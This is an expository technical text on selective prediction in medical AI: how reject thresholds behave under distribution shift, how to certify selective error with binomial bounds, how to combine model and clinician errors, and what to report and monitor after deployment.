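In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) show what happens when a system keeps its old thresholds. They trained five networks to tell malignant nodules from benign ones, using a dataset of 5,000 images. They scored uncertainty with mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree.

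The system first sends images with high disagreement to a radiologist. For the rest, it recommends a needle biopsy if the probability of malignancy is high, suggests no biopsy if it is low, and sends those in between to the radiologist too. The researchers set the thresholds on images they had not used for training. They aimed for at least 95% of biopsy recommendations to be for malignant nodules (the positive predictive value, or PPV), and at least 98% of "no biopsy" suggestions to be for benign ones.

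When the first step was meant to pass 80% of images, the system sent 31% of held-out images from the same dataset to a radiologist and had a PPV of 95.1%. The researchers then trained a final set of five networks, fixed all the thresholds and applied the system to 614 images from a second dataset.

The main version was meant to pass 50% of images through the first step. On the new images it passed only 20.5%, because the networks disagreed more. Here are the results for that version and for four others with different targets:

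| Share meant to pass the first step | Sent to a radiologist | Biopsies recommended | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.7% | 94 | 76.6% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 178 | 65.2% |
| 80% | 63.0% | 221 | 62.4% |
| 90% | 74.3% | 152 | 77.0% |
| 95% | 73.9% | 154 | 77.3% |

The last two versions recommended fewer biopsies than the 80% version because each version has its own probability thresholds. None came near a PPV of 95%.

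Part of the drop comes from the class mix. Malignant nodules made up 71.5% of the first dataset but only 38.4% of the second. If the model treated each class as before, the odds that a recommended biopsy is for a malignant nodule would change in proportion to the odds in the whole dataset:

new odds = (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.384 / 0.616) / (0.715 / 0.285) = 4.7

This corresponds to a PPV of about 83%. The main version's PPV was 76.6% over 94 recommendations (95% interval roughly 67% to 84%), so the class mix alone could explain its shortfall, but it cannot explain the 80% version's PPV of 62.4% (95% interval about 56% to 69%). The model also got worse at separating the classes, with AUROC falling from 0.938 to 0.787, and its calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

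Sadib and colleagues found no malignant nodules among the system's "no biopsy" suggestions, but there were only six, and six correct out of six is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 61%. The system failed mostly by deferring cases to the radiologist, which is safer than missing cancers but leaves little reason to use it.

Some of the thresholds were unstable even without a shift. Across five parts of the first dataset, the probability below which the system suggested no biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38, because few of the 400 images used to set it had low probabilities. Mutual information also ranked errors less well than the highest class probability on the first dataset, with an AURC of 0.045 against 0.031 (lower is better).

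Confidence can also change too little when a model has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about videos, then gave it only a third as many frames. Its more confident answers were still more accurate, but its confidence changed only modestly. A fixed threshold would therefore keep accepting most answers even though the model had much less evidence for them.

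### What a guarantee assumes

Formal guarantees do not solve the problem, because they usually assume that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they could have arrived in any order. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes conformal risk control, which uses labelled data to set a threshold that keeps the expected loss below a chosen limit. The method assumes only exchangeability, which a change of hospital violates.

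*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee good predictions everywhere under an arbitrary shift. A method must either assume something about how the data change or decline to answer some cases. Each of the following remedies makes such an assumption.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

A system can reject cases that look unlike its training data, however confident the model is. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested this on models that estimate a number from an image, such as the volume of a heart chamber. One score is the average distance between the model's internal features for the new image and those for the ten most similar training images. Another is the density of training images around the new image. They set the threshold to reject 5% of validation images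 similar to the training data.

The models also gave intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so without a shift, but on the six real datasets with a shift, none of the five standard methods reached 90%. For heart volume, the intervals contained the true value for only 60% to 80% of images. Rejecting unfamiliar images worked well compared with the other methods, but Gustafsson and colleagues found that the remaining intervals were still too narrow in many cases.

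The remedy depends on unfamiliar cases being the ones the model gets wrong. The severity shift in RETINA is a counterexample, because a detector might reject photographs of severe disease that the model classifies correctly. Combining familiarity with confidence may work better. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs*, Heng and Soh (2025) found that selective prediction became more robust when they combined distance from the training data with the model's class scores.

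Another option is to train the rejection rule together with the model. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) used 18 datasets to compare a learned rule with one that rejects cases with wide prediction intervals. The researchers set both thresholds to accept 70% of ordinary cases, then applied them to cases from the tail of a variable they had held out. The learned rule's rejection rate rose by a median of 19 percentage points, compared with 5 for the interval-width rule, and it rose more on 15 of the 18 datasets. On some datasets, the interval-width rule rejected a smaller share of the unusual cases than of the ordinary ones. The experiment does not show that the learned rule's advantage grows with the size of the shift.

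### Reweighting

If only the class mix has changed, a designer can correct the probabilities without new labelled cases, provided the new share of positives is known. With s for the old share and s′ for the new one,

new odds of disease = old odds × [s′ / (1 − s′)] / [s / (1 − s)]

This changes which cases look uncertain. With the shares from the two thyroid datasets, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.69 and a probability of 0.20 becomes 0.06, so the first case goes from being the more certain of the two to the less certain.

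Sadib and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate PPV for other populations. With the first step set to pass 80% of images, PPV would be 94.8% if 70% of nodules were malignant and 29.3% if 5% were. They warn that the calculation assumes the model's performance within each class stays the same across populations. Where cancers are rare, they may be smaller or harder to see.

A shift in the inputs needs a different weight for each case. Suppose 10% of a clinic's photographs came from an old camera, and a new clinic uses that camera for 40%. Each old-camera photograph then gets a weight of 4 (40/10) and each of the others 0.67 (60/90), and

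estimated selective error = Σ wᵢ · g(xᵢ) · [h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] / Σ wᵢ · g(xᵢ)

If the error rate among retained cases is 12% for the old camera and 2% for the others, and coverage is the same for both, the estimate rises from 3% to 6%. This assumes that a given photograph implies the same diagnosis in both clinics, and that the original data include every kind of photograph the new clinic produces. For the US networks in RETINA, weighting the US photographs could not have accounted for artefacts that did not occur in them.

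### Scores designed for shift

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) propose two scores for data that mix ordinary cases, distorted cases and cases outside the model's classes. Both are based on margins, which reflect how far the model's score for one class exceeds its scores for the others, and neither requires retraining. Liang and colleagues report that these scores were more effective and reliable than existing ones across a range of classification tasks.

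The margin between raw class scores may offer little to a system with two classes, because it ranks cases in the same order as the highest class probability. Such a margin could not have prevented the collapse of the single network in RETINA.

### Rejecting unreliable probabilities

Some users need an accurate risk more than a yes-or-no answer. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) give the example of a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but the 30% risk may change the patient's care. Their system therefore rejects a case when the predicted probability is likely to be unreliable, even if it is far from 0.5. The goal is for predicted risks to match observed rates among the retained patients, so that about 30% of those with a predicted risk of 30% develop cancer.

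One method keeps the original model fixed and trains a second network to decide which cases to retain. To prepare this network for shifts, the method alters the training data in many ways and trains the network to keep calibration error low on the altered versions. On several image tasks and on lung cancer risk prediction, this reduced calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, by 18% to 25% compared with simpler rules such as rejecting low-confidence predictions.

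The method depends on how well the simulated changes prepare the network for the real one, which Fisch and colleagues say is not guaranteed. It also aims for accurate risk estimates on the retained cases rather than lower selective error. Under their rule, a patient whose true and predicted risks are both 50% is a good case to retain, although a yes-or-no answer would be wrong half the time.

### Local labels

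The most dependable remedy is to label a sample of cases from the new hospital. The sample shows which of the three problems has occurred, and a fairly small one can reveal that the ranking has failed completely. With 400 labelled cases, a designer can compare the error rates of the more and less certain halves. In the US photographs, dropout sampling had an error rate of about 2.6% in the more certain half and 15.6% in the less certain half. A gap of that size in 400 cases would have a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 19 percentage points. In the Indian photographs the gap was only 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero in such a sample.

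If the ranking still works, local labels can be used to correct the score's values. In the endoscopy study, the researchers fitted temperature scaling on about 30% of the images with unfamiliar resolutions and tested it on the rest. The calibration error fell from 0.172 to 0.039, averaged over 20 random splits. As usual with two classes, temperature scaling did not reorder the cases, so AUROC stayed at 0.72.

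If the ranking has failed, local labels can help choose a different model. Band and colleagues repeated their search for the best training settings, judging each network on a validation set with equal numbers of US and Indian photographs. They had only 733 distinct Indian photographs, and no network trained on them. The table shows AUROC averaged over all coverages, first with settings chosen on US photographs alone and then with settings chosen on both. Radial MFVI is a variant that draws the random weights differently.

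| Ensemble | India | US |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | 0.794 → 0.869 | 0.954 → 0.952 |
| MFVI | 0.920 → 0.915 | 0.881 → 0.850 |
| Radial MFVI | 0.762 → 0.953 | 0.895 → 0.806 |
| Rank-1 | 0.883 → 0.844 | 0.903 → 0.917 |

After the search over training settings, Radial MFVI went from the worst of the four methods in India to the best, but its AUROC in the United States fell by 0.089. The Rank-1 ensemble, one of the three that had not collapsed, got worse in India. The researchers chose the settings by accuracy rather than AUROC, which may explain why the search did not improve every method. The choice of settings mattered about as much as the choice of method, and the researchers could not have chosen the settings well from the US photographs alone.

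## Setting the threshold and deciding whether to use the system

A designer first decides whether to base the threshold on the harm mistakes cause, a target error rate or the available staff. The designer then finds the threshold's value on labelled cases kept apart from the test data, freezes it, and tests the system together with the people who will handle the rejected cases.

### Cost, error target or workload

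Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and passing a case to a specialist costs 20. If the model has a probability u of being wrong, answering costs 100u on average, so rejecting is cheaper when u is above 0.2. This is Chow's rule:

reject if probability of error > cost of a rejection / cost of an error

It is often hard to weigh errors against rejections, for instance when an error is a missed cancer and a rejection takes a specialist's time. A designer can instead set a target for the selective error and retain as many cases as the target allows. If staff time is the constraint, the designer fixes coverage so that the system rejects only as many cases as the specialists can read, starting with the most uncertain.

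The idealized model from earlier sections has calibrated probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that model, a cost ratio of 0.2, an error target of 10% and a workload of 60 rejections per 100 cases all give a threshold of 0.2. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the three approaches have the same kind of optimal strategy when the true probabilities are known. For each case, the system chooses the answer with the lowest expected cost, then retains the case if that cost is below a threshold and rejects it if the cost is above. To meet a target exactly, the system may need to choose at random whether to retain cases that fall on the threshold.

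Choosing an error target therefore implies a judgment about how bad a rejection is compared with an error, even if nobody has stated it. In the idealized model, the selective error is 10%, but the least certain retained cases have a 20% chance of error. A designer who chooses a 10% target is treating a rejection as one fifth as bad as an error. Estimating the local error rate at the threshold shows whether the implied ratio is reasonable.

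The average cost per case also shows whether selective prediction is worthwhile. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, write it as

average cost = selective error × coverage + rejection cost × (1 − coverage)

with the cost of an error set to 1. Here it is 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16. Answering every case would cost 0.25, and rejecting every case 0.20.

Chow's rule requires a score that equals the probability of error. If an overconfident model gives a score of 0.1 to cases that are wrong 30% of the time, the rule retains cases it should reject. Setting a threshold to meet an error target or a workload requires only a score that ranks cases well, because the designer finds the threshold from labelled cases or from the number of rejections. A designer who knows the loss from each error and each rejection but has a poorly calibrated score can recalibrate it, or try different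 thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total loss.

When some errors are worse than others, the score should be the expected cost of the best answer. Suppose a missed disease costs 10, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.5:

| Probability of disease | Expected cost of "healthy" | Expected cost of "ill" | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.94 | refer |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.40 | answer "ill" |

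Ranking by the highest class probability would reject the second patient before the first, which is the wrong way round.

The specialist can also be wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even thresholds that include both the cost of a review and the expert's error rate. In the simplest case, where all errors cost the same,

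reject if probability of error > (cost of review / cost of an error) + expert's error rate

With the original costs of 20 and 100 and an expert who is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.3. This calculation needs the expert's error rate on the cases in question, which may be much higher than their average.

### Separate data for the threshold

A threshold chosen on the test data makes the test results look too good. When many thresholds are compared, the one with the lowest observed error probably benefited from luck, which makes the reported error too low.

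*ShiftGuard* shows how to separate the data. It used 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 to train a network, 2,000 to choose the best version of it, and another 2,000 to build the uncertainty scores and list candidate thresholds. It then chose the threshold on another 1,000 calibration pictures and measured the result on 10,000 test pictures. *LEC* (2025) follows the same principle, learning the threshold only from calibration data and then fixing it for the test.

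All photographs of one patient should go into the same part of the data. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the system handles patients it has already seen.

### What 299 cases can prove

A low error rate on the calibration cases may still be luck, so the designer needs an upper bound on the true selective error. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the exact binomial bound. If the system retains m calibration cases and gets k of them wrong, the bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only δ:

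Σ (m choose j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j = 0, 1, …, k

With no errors, only one term is left:

(1 − b)ᵐ = δ

Showing with 95% confidence that the selective error is below 1% requires b = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Then m = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the system needs 299 retained cases without an error. At 40% coverage, that takes about 750 labelled cases.

A good system can easily fail this test. Even if its true selective error is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. A larger sample with one error in 473 retained cases, or two in 628, would support the same claim, provided the designer fixed the sample size in advance. Adding cases after each error until the bound looks good would invalidate the claim.

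The figure of 299 also applies only to a single threshold chosen before looking at the calibration labels. If the designer compares several thresholds, each needs a stricter bound, because any of them could pass by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates:

| Thresholds compared | Retained cases needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 10 | 528 |
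| 20 | 597 |

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to avoid the correction. The designer picks one threshold on separate development data, then uses the calibration data only to check it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the threshold instead. Their algorithm ranks the m labelled cases by confidence, tries the middle case as the cutoff, and computes the bound. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a more lenient cutoff. Otherwise, it tries a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about log₂ m steps, and the algorithm divides δ by that number.

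This correction is probably too small. The proof treats the cutoffs as fixed in advance, but each one depends on the errors found at the previous step. A strict correction would count every cutoff the search might have tried. The algorithm returns the last cutoff it tried, along with its bound, so a designer should check that this bound meets the target.

In their experiments the bounds held. On CIFAR-10, they used about 5,000 pictures to set thresholds at 99.9% confidence and another 5,000 to test them:

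| Target error | Bound | Error on test pictures | Coverage on test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

With fewer calibration cases, the bound is looser and the system has to reject more. *ShiftGuard* measured this at a 5% target with 95% confidence, using entropy as the score and then a combination of entropy, highest class probability and distance from the training data:

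| Calibration pictures | Coverage with entropy | Coverage with the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | not certified |
| 500 | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 80.6% |

"Not certified" means no threshold met the target, so the system rejected every picture. The combined score was worse than entropy alone at ranking errors, so the retained cases included more errors, which raised the bound.

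*ShiftGuard* also distinguishes the target, the bound and the observed error. With 1,000 calibration pictures and entropy as the score, the target was 5%, the bound 4.03% and the error on the test pictures 2.05%. The bound is far above the observed error mainly because it had to hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size at once. The system made 15 errors on the 846 calibration pictures it retained, which would have given a bound of about 2.7% for a single threshold fixed beforehand.

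### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and future cases to be independent draws from the same population. Using the system at a new hospital or with a new camera can break this condition. Several scans of one patient are not independent, so 299 scans from 100 patients are weaker evidence than 299 scans from different patients. The model and the score must also stay fixed, and the labels must be correct.

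Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average error on retained cases. It does not limit the chance of error for an individual patient, and one group can have a much higher error rate than the rest.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to coverage, the share of cases the system retains. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that earlier methods, including Geifman and El-Yaniv's, do not jointly guarantee the error rate, coverage and the usefulness of the system. A designer who has promised to save a clinic half its readings should therefore report a separate interval for coverage.

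*LEC* keeps the probability of error on a retained case below the target on average over possible calibration sets. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound aims to hold for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets, so it gives more protection against an unrepresentative one.

### Lung cancer slides

In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) tested frozen thresholds on patients from outside the training data. They trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, using up to 941 microscope slides, one per patient, from a public American collection.

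The system cuts each slide into about a thousand tiles and estimates each tile's uncertainty by running the model 30 times with dropout. It discards tiles whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, then averages the predictions and uncertainties of the rest to get the slide's prediction and uncertainty. It keeps the slide only if the slide's uncertainty is below a second threshold.

The researchers chose both thresholds to maximize Youden's index, which here is

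J = share of wrong predictions rejected − share of right predictions rejected

Dolezal and colleagues noted that earlier studies had chosen thresholds by hand after seeing the validation data's uncertainty scores. To avoid this, they divided each training set into five parts and found the best thresholds on each part in turn. They kept the smallest of the five tile thresholds and the largest of the five slide thresholds, then applied them to new patients.

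Youden's index (J) is convenient, but it ignores how harmful an error is compared with a rejection. Rejecting a small group of cases raises J whenever the group's error rate is above the model's overall rate, because the group then contains a larger share of all the errors than of all the correct predictions. If the error rate rises steadily with uncertainty, J is therefore highest when cases at the threshold have an error rate equal to the overall rate. With that threshold, a model that is wrong 2% of the time would reject cases with a 3% chance of error, even if a pathologist would be wrong about them more often.

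The main outside test used 416 patients from a different collection. A standard network had an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 85.3% on all of them. On the patients the uncertainty-based system retained, AUROC was 0.99 and accuracy was 97.5%. No model had an AUROC above 0.75 on the rejected patients, so the thresholds did separate easy patients from hard ones.

The rise from 0.93 to 0.99 probably overstates the benefit of rejection, because the two figures come from different networks and the second system also discarded uncertain tiles. Comparing the retained patients with all patients under the same system would isolate the effect.

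On 186 patients from the Mayo Clinic, the standard network was 94.1% accurate, while the system that rejects uncertain cases was 100% accurate on the patients it retained. Dolezal and colleagues report that it retained 71% to 95% of the patients, depending on how much data the network had trained on. Finding no errors in roughly 130 to 175 patients is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%.

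When one cancer type was ten times as common as the other in the training data, networks that rejected uncertain slides did no better on the slides they kept than standard networks did on all slides. Dolezal and colleagues could not tell whether the imbalance or the shortage of examples was responsible, because even the largest of these experiments had only 26 slides of the rarer type.

The system also received 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither type, so any diagnosis would be wrong. It rejected 78.5% of them but still gave a confident diagnosis for the other 862. A clinic would need another check to keep such slides out of the system.

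### Brain tumour scans

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) reports a much smaller set of rejections in more detail. A vision–language model sorted 1,000 MRI images into three tumour types and "no tumour". The system rejected an image if the highest class probability was below 0.6 or the entropy was above 1.0.

| | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
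|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before rejection | 34 of 1,000 | 3.40% | 2.44–4.71% |
| Images rejected | 18 of 1,000 | 1.80% | 1.14–2.83% |
| Errors caught | 12 of 34 | 35.3% | 21.5–52.1% |
| Errors among rejected images | 12 of 18 | 66.7% | 43.8–83.7% |
| Errors among retained images | 22 of 982 | 2.24% | 1.48–3.37% |

Rejecting 18 images at random would catch 0.6 errors on average and leave the error rate at 3.40%. A perfect rule would catch 18 errors and reduce the error rate to 1.63%. The actual rule achieved 65.5% of that reduction, with an interval of 41.9% to 87.8%. The score is clearly much better than chance, but its exact benefit is uncertain.

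The relevant comparison for judging the rule is between the error rates of rejected and retained images, and their intervals are far apart. The intervals for the error rate before and after rejection overlap, but both rates come from mostly the same images, so the overlap is not evidence that the rule failed.

Alshamlan chose the thresholds by trial during development, and the surviving records do not show which data were used. If they were the test images, the results overstate the system's performance. The thresholds may also be too lenient. The system rejected only 1.5 images for each error it caught, and 22 errors remained. If the probabilities are calibrated, a cutoff of 0.6 retains some images with nearly a 40% chance of error, which would make sense only if having a radiologist read an image were about 40% as bad as a mistake.

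The records do not include the probabilities for individual images, so Alshamlan could not test other thresholds or draw the risk–coverage curve. The error-detection AUROC could be anywhere from 0.351 to 0.996. The count of 12 errors caught is reconstructed from three recorded percentages, but no other count fits them. The images also lack patient identifiers, so some may come from the same patient, which would make the intervals too narrow.

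In 33 of the 34 errors, the model confused one tumour type with another. In the remaining error it missed a tumour, and the records do not show whether the system rejected that image. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid missed tumours therefore can't tell whether rejection helped.

### Who handles the rejected cases

The cases that a model passes to specialists are often hard for people too. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, studied ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, each assessed by about 14 doctors. Like the model, the doctors made more mistakes on cases where the model was less certain. But their error rate rose more slowly, so beyond some level of uncertainty they were more accurate than the model.

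To score the model and the doctors together, count every final answer, whoever gave it. If R is the model's error rate on retained cases and H the doctors' error rate on rejected ones,

joint error = coverage × R + (1 − coverage) × H

The model from earlier sorts 1,000 cases into five groups of 200 and makes 4, 12, 30, 58 and 60 errors in them. Suppose doctors would make 10, 14, 20, 28 and 40 errors in the same groups, an average error rate of 11.2%. The last column shows the joint error a designer would expect if they assumed that doctors had this average rate in every group.

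| Coverage | Model's errors | Doctors' errors | Joint error | Expected from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 164 | 0 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 80% | 104 | 40 | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| 60% | 46 | 68 | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| 40% | 16 | 88 | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 4 | 102 | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| 0% | 0 | 112 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

The best coverage is 40%, because the doctors make more errors than the model in the first two groups and fewer in the last three. Rejecting more cases makes the result worse, although the selective error keeps falling. The joint system is only slightly more accurate than the doctors alone, so its main benefit is that they read 40% fewer cases. Estimating the gain in accuracy from the average error rate would have made it look more than three times as large.

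If the system sent a random 60% of cases to the doctors instead of choosing them by uncertainty, the joint error would be 13.3%. The uncertainty score therefore accounts for 2.9 percentage points of the improvement over the model alone, and having doctors read more cases accounts for the other 3.1.

Konuk and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. At the best coverage, joint systems did better than either doctors or models alone. With images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 4% higher while doctors read 75% fewer cases. The best coverage varied widely between methods. On familiar data, it was 60% for one and 95% for another. It also tended to be lower in new hospitals or with new machines, so a threshold chosen on familiar data may not work well there.

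These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test results to choose the best coverage and picked the uncertainty measure with the lowest joint error for each model. The doctors also assessed the patients independently, so the study could not show how they would behave when a system passed them a case.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that behaviour directly. In the study, 259 clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, for heart failure and for chronic lung disease. Everyone assessed three patients without AI, then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions. The other saw only the correct ones, with a message in place of each wrong one saying that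 the model was deferring to the clinician.

For conditions the model got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction. Hiding the prediction restored part of that accuracy, but clinicians then left significantly more conditions untreated than they had without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

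The rejection rule in this experiment was unrealistically good, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. To imitate an imperfect system, they also hid some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those hidden. A poor uncertainty score therefore did not cause the change in behaviour. A designer can't assume that people treat a rejected case as they would without the model, and needs to measure people's errors in the actual workflow.

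*READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, similarly argues that a rejection rate alone cannot show whether a system is acceptable, because the rate leaves out what happens to the rejected cases. The paper evaluates human review as part of the system.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a selective predictor:

- **Threshold:** its value, what determined it, which data the designer used and how many candidates were compared.
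- **Coverage and errors:** the number of cases and errors among retained and rejected cases, with 95% intervals.
- **Local error rate:** the error rate among the least certain retained cases.
- **Comparisons:** random rejection at the same coverage, and the highest class probability if the system uses a more elaborate score.
- **Class mix:** the share of positives before and after rejection, without which AUPRC is uninterpretable.
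- **Groups:** coverage and selective error for each relevant group.
- **New data:** results from the place where the system will run, with the threshold unchanged.
- **People:** the joint error with the staff who will read the rejected cases, the errors of the same staff working alone, and the time they need.

The last item should usually decide whether to use the system. A lower selective error is not enough if the joint system makes more harmful mistakes than the staff alone, or saves too little of their time to justify the cost.

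### What to monitor

Once the system is in use, specialists label the rejected cases as part of their work, but nobody checks the retained ones. A clinic therefore has to pay for an audit of a random sample of retained cases to estimate the system's selective error.

| What to track | Extra labels needed | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | none | The scores have moved |
| Share of positive predictions among retained cases | none | The class mix or the model's behaviour has changed |
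| Model's error rate on rejected cases | none beyond the specialists' answers | The score may rank errors less well |
| Model's error rate on a random sample of retained cases | yes | The system is no longer as safe as in testing |
| Specialists' errors and time per rejected case | some second readings | The workload or the type of case has changed |

For a clinic with 1,000 cases a month and an expected coverage of 70%, monthly coverage would usually vary between 67% and 73% by chance alone. Coverage outside that range is worth investigating, even if it is higher than expected, because overconfidence on unfamiliar cases raises coverage.

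Changes in selective error take longer to detect. Suppose the clinic audits 200 retained cases a month, expects 2% errors and raises an alarm at nine or more. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs in about 2% of months. If the error rate has risen to 5%, the alarm goes off in about two thirds of months, so the clinic would probably notice within two months. The clinic should decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm, for example by sending all cases to specialists until someone finds the cause. After any change to the model, the camera or the score, it should set and test the threshold again on new labelled cases.
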